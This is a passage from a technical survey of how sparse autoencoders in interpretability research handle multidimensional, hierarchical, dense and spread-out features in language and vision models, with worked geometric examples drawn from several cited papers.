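A more serious objection is that some features may need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might vary independently, and dog breeds exclude one another, so neither would form an irreducible feature.

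"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by sorting the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and plotting the part of the activations that each cluster reconstructed. Three clusters each showed a circle, with the days of the week in order around one, the months around another and the years of the twentieth century around the third. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

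Mistral 7B uses the circle of days to calculate. It correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

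The equation x = Dz can represent a circle around the origin. Three directions in the plane can reproduce every point with at most two active features, one more than an ordinary feature needs. A sphere in three dimensions needs four directions, with up to three active. But the individual weights mean little, because only the whole group gives the position on the circle.

The number of directions needed changes if the code may use only one active feature for each point on the circle. With n evenly spaced directions, the worst point lies halfway between two of them, at an angle of 180°/n from each. The best weight leaves an error of sin(180°/n) times the point's length. Keeping the error to at most 20 percent therefore requires 16 directions, 10 percent requires 32, and 1 percent requires 315. On a sphere, an error of at most 10 percent requires at least 399 directions, because each one covers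 about 0.25 percent of the surface.

| Directions around the circle | Largest error with one active | Total weight at the same point with two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 71% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 38% | 1.08 |
| 24 | 13% | 1.01 |

The last column shows why an SAE with an L1 penalty may use more than three directions even though three are enough. More directions allow smaller weights, which reduce the penalty. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs and had a slightly lower loss.

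This tiling could leave too few atoms for rare features. In one of the paper's simulations, the most common feature was a curved shape whose loss kept falling slowly as it received more atoms. An SAE with 100 million atoms then found only 3 million features, because most of its atoms went to the curve. But in the same paper, SAEs trained on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre did not tile them, and the loss levelled off early. Points on the circles in GPT-2 also vary in this way, so tiling may be less of a problem in real networks than in the simulation.

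*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs represent curved shapes, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a small fixed group of atoms would span each shape. The researchers trained five types of SAE with between 64 and 256 active features. On average, adding atoms to a group kept increasing the variance explained until the group had many more atoms than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, and so recurred every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

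Raising k does not always help. On synthetic shapes, small groups of atoms captured the shapes best when k was about 4, and did worse at lower and higher values. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped atoms after training, using a statistical model of which atoms tend to activate together or exclude one another. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political leaning. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used for grouping, did not separate the known groups, because atoms that share a shape can be nearly orthogonal. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping as a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things blur the groups.

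They also suggest that SAEs with different random seeds disagree because many tilings of a shape are equally good, but this explains little for a circle. If two SAEs each place four or more evenly spaced directions on the circle, every direction in one lies within 45 degrees of a direction in the other. The cosine between them is then at least 0.707, which passes the usual matching threshold of 0.7. SAEs can disagree more on shapes with more dimensions.

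### Seven days or a continuous circle

The circle of days may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for each day of the week and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved an early-layer activation around the curve in equal steps. The network's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The network was least sensitive to small changes at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outwards like spokes.

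The arcs between days do not seem to represent time of day, although that would be an obvious candidate. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the network predicted, whereas steering along a separate direction for late versus early changed it by one to two hours. Neither sentences expressing uncertainty between two days nor ordinary web text produced activations in the gaps between days.

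Seven directions arranged like spokes fit the sparse-coding model well, with one atom for each day of the week and one active at a time. The network needs the order of the days for calendar arithmetic. The active atom alone doesn't show that order, but the dictionary does, because the atoms of neighbouring days overlap most. The model therefore needs no change for this example. A continuous quantity would still need a group of directions, and a circular plot alone can't show whether a researcher has found a continuous quantity or a set of separate directions.

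### The geometry each encoder assumes

An SAE can also miss structure that its dictionary could describe. Hindupur and colleagues explain this by treating the encoder's nonlinear function as a projection, which replaces the pre-activations with the nearest code that the SAE allows. ReLU allows any code without negative weights, and TopK further requires that at most k weights be nonzero. The allowed codes determine the region of activation space in which each feature can be active, and a feature can match a concept only if the concept occupies a region of that shape.

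With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to a single concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. With TopK, only the k features with the largest pre-activations are active, so the region where a feature is active consists of wedges that start from a common point. These wedges can separate concepts by angle, but using a fixed k means assuming that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

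The days of the week show the difference. Suppose the seven spokes are evenly spaced and activations on each spoke have lengths between 0.7 and 1.5. The midpoint between the longest Tuesday and the longest Thursday then lies on Wednesday's spoke, at length 0.94. If a flat boundary has all Wednesdays on one side, this point must be on that side, but if all Tuesdays and Thursdays are on the other side, the point must be there instead. So no ReLU or JumpReLU feature can be active for all Wednesdays and no other day. TopK with k = 1 and one atom per day always selects the right day, because the atom at the smallest angle has the largest dot product. Plots by Bhalla and colleagues show the same contrast in trained SAEs, where TopK features divided the space around the days by angle and features trained with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines.

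Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions, both in synthetic data and in real activations. They then designed an encoder, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts the other SAEs had missed. Because they tested SpaDE on the same two properties they designed it for, the result shows that the choice of encoder matters, but not that SpaDE is better in general.

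Hindupur and colleagues also mention "onion" features, whose meaning depends on their magnitude. If a vector means one thing at length 1 and something else at length 10, scaling it changes the feature's meaning as well as its strength. This violates the model's assumption of linearity, so describing such features requires a different model rather than just a different encoder.

### Features that depend on one another

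The equation x ≈ Dz puts no restriction on how often features occur together, but the usual training objectives favour some patterns of co-occurrence over others. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* examines this for image models, which compute a separate activation for each patch of an image. The objective adds up a separate loss for each patch, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. It therefore treats the features of neighbouring patches as statistically independent.

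Real images violate this assumption, because an object usually covers several neighbouring patches. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than random patches from the same image did, and nearby patches were more alike than distant ones in every layer. Since the objective doesn't reward a feature for covering a whole region, a feature for grass or a staircase can have holes in the middle of the object.

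The paper's remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a part for local detail and a part that neighbouring patches share, and penalises differences between neighbours in the shared part. It recovered the true features better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but those data had the same two-part structure, which favours the method. More convincingly, it made DINOv2 features match concepts and regions better for all four types of SAE tested, although it reconstructed fine detail less accurately. The method changes the objective but still models each activation as a sparse sum of atoms from one dictionary.

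Features within one activation don't have to be independent either. Dorrell's sufficient condition for features to remain separate under the L1 objective is that while any one of them is off, the others still reach both ends of their ranges. Features for rain and umbrellas could therefore be strongly correlated and still remain separate, as long as some texts mention umbrellas prominently without rain and others mention rain prominently without umbrellas.

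Hierarchies fail this condition because the "labrador" feature never varies while the "dog" feature is off. If an optimal dictionary leaves the labrador direction in the reconstruction error, its atom for dogs has to absorb some of that direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that representing hierarchies requires an encoder that chooses features one at a time. They assume that features at different levels, such as "dog" and "labrador", have orthogonal directions, while features at the same level, such as "labrador" and "poodle", may overlap. Ordinary SAEs, which are biased towards nearly orthogonal atoms, failed to reproduce this pattern in a synthetic hierarchy, but an SAE that uses matching pursuit preserved it.

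Suppose an input contains "dog" and "labrador" with weight 1 each and an unrelated feature with weight 0.4. The atoms for labrador and poodle have a cosine of 0.6, and all other pairs are orthogonal. The input's dot products with the atoms are then 1 for dog, 1 for labrador, 0.6 for poodle and 0.4 for the unrelated feature. A TopK encoder with k = 3 that uses the atoms as its encoder rows therefore selects dog, labrador and poodle, and leaves out the unrelated feature. Matching pursuit subtracts dog and labrador first, which reduces the dot product for poodle to zero, and then selects the unrelated feature.

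This example assumes a correct dictionary, but SAEs with matching pursuit failed to learn one from the hierarchical data of SynthSAEBench. Choosing features step by step can therefore correct a code without correcting the dictionary. The equation itself can represent hierarchies if k is large enough to include both parents and children.

### Features that are active on many inputs

Sparsity limits only how many features are active on each input, so a feature could be active on every token without violating the sparsity assumption. But each such feature takes up one of the k features an SAE can use on each token. If ten features are always active, an SAE with k = 50 has only 40 left for everything else.

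SAEs do learn some features that are active very often. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the two most common features in several SAEs for GPT-2 small always tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40 percent of tokens and was stronger later in the text, and the other was active on about 35 percent and was stronger earlier. They also found pairs of frequent features with nearly opposite atoms, which they conjectured came from failures of optimisation.

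Later evidence suggests that dense features reflect something in the activations. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) defined dense features as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these features' atoms from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other atoms did not have this effect.

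Most features active on more than 30 percent of tokens belonged to opposed pairs. Dorrell's analysis of the L1 objective explains these pairs without assuming that training failed. Under this objective, a variable that is rarely at its minimum gets two opposite atoms. The constant vector b sits near the variable's median, so each atom is active on at most about half of the inputs. Dorrell also reports that the pairs disappear when an SAE allows signed weights. That halves the number of atoms but doesn't reduce the number of active features, since only one member of each pair was active at a time.

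Some dense features have a clear function. Sun and colleagues found features that track the position within a sentence or paragraph, the topic under discussion, or the first letter of the next token. When they removed the direction of one pair of opposed features from the activations, the entropy of the network's predictions fell, meaning the network became less uncertain. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

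If a network has only a few dense variables, a slightly larger k is enough. If it has many, a better fix is a two-part model, x ≈ Bu + Dz, where B has few columns and the weights u need not be sparse. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training, which is a simple case where B has a single column.

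### Variation spread over many dimensions

A dense component with many dimensions is harder to accommodate. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse what an L1 penalty does to it. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

x = av + bg,

where v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The vector g varies randomly over q further orthogonal directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all the true directions, and the code minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This code keeps on average at most a share

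√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√q/(2b),

of the squared length of the spread-out part. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue has a weight of 0.9. The spread-out part is just as strong overall, but the code keeps at most 48 percent of its squared length when q = 100, 5 percent when q = 400 and 0.3 percent when q = 900. The penalty sets every weight below 0.1 to zero, and the more directions share the variation, the smaller each weight becomes.

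Ma and colleagues tested whether features that seem to respond to reasoning represent reasoning itself or only respond to particular words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text. They then took a few of the words that most activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all their criteria for representing reasoning itself.

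These tests show that researchers can easily mistake a feature that responds to certain words for one that represents reasoning. They are weaker evidence that reasoning is spread over many dimensions, because the theorem assumes this and the experiments don't measure it. Even if each kind of reasoning step had its own atom, a search for features that separate two collections of text would favour features for words that occur throughout one of them. If the variation really is spread over hundreds of dimensions, raising k helps only once k is in the hundreds, and the model then rules out much less. A separate dense part could preserve the variation but would not divide it into features.
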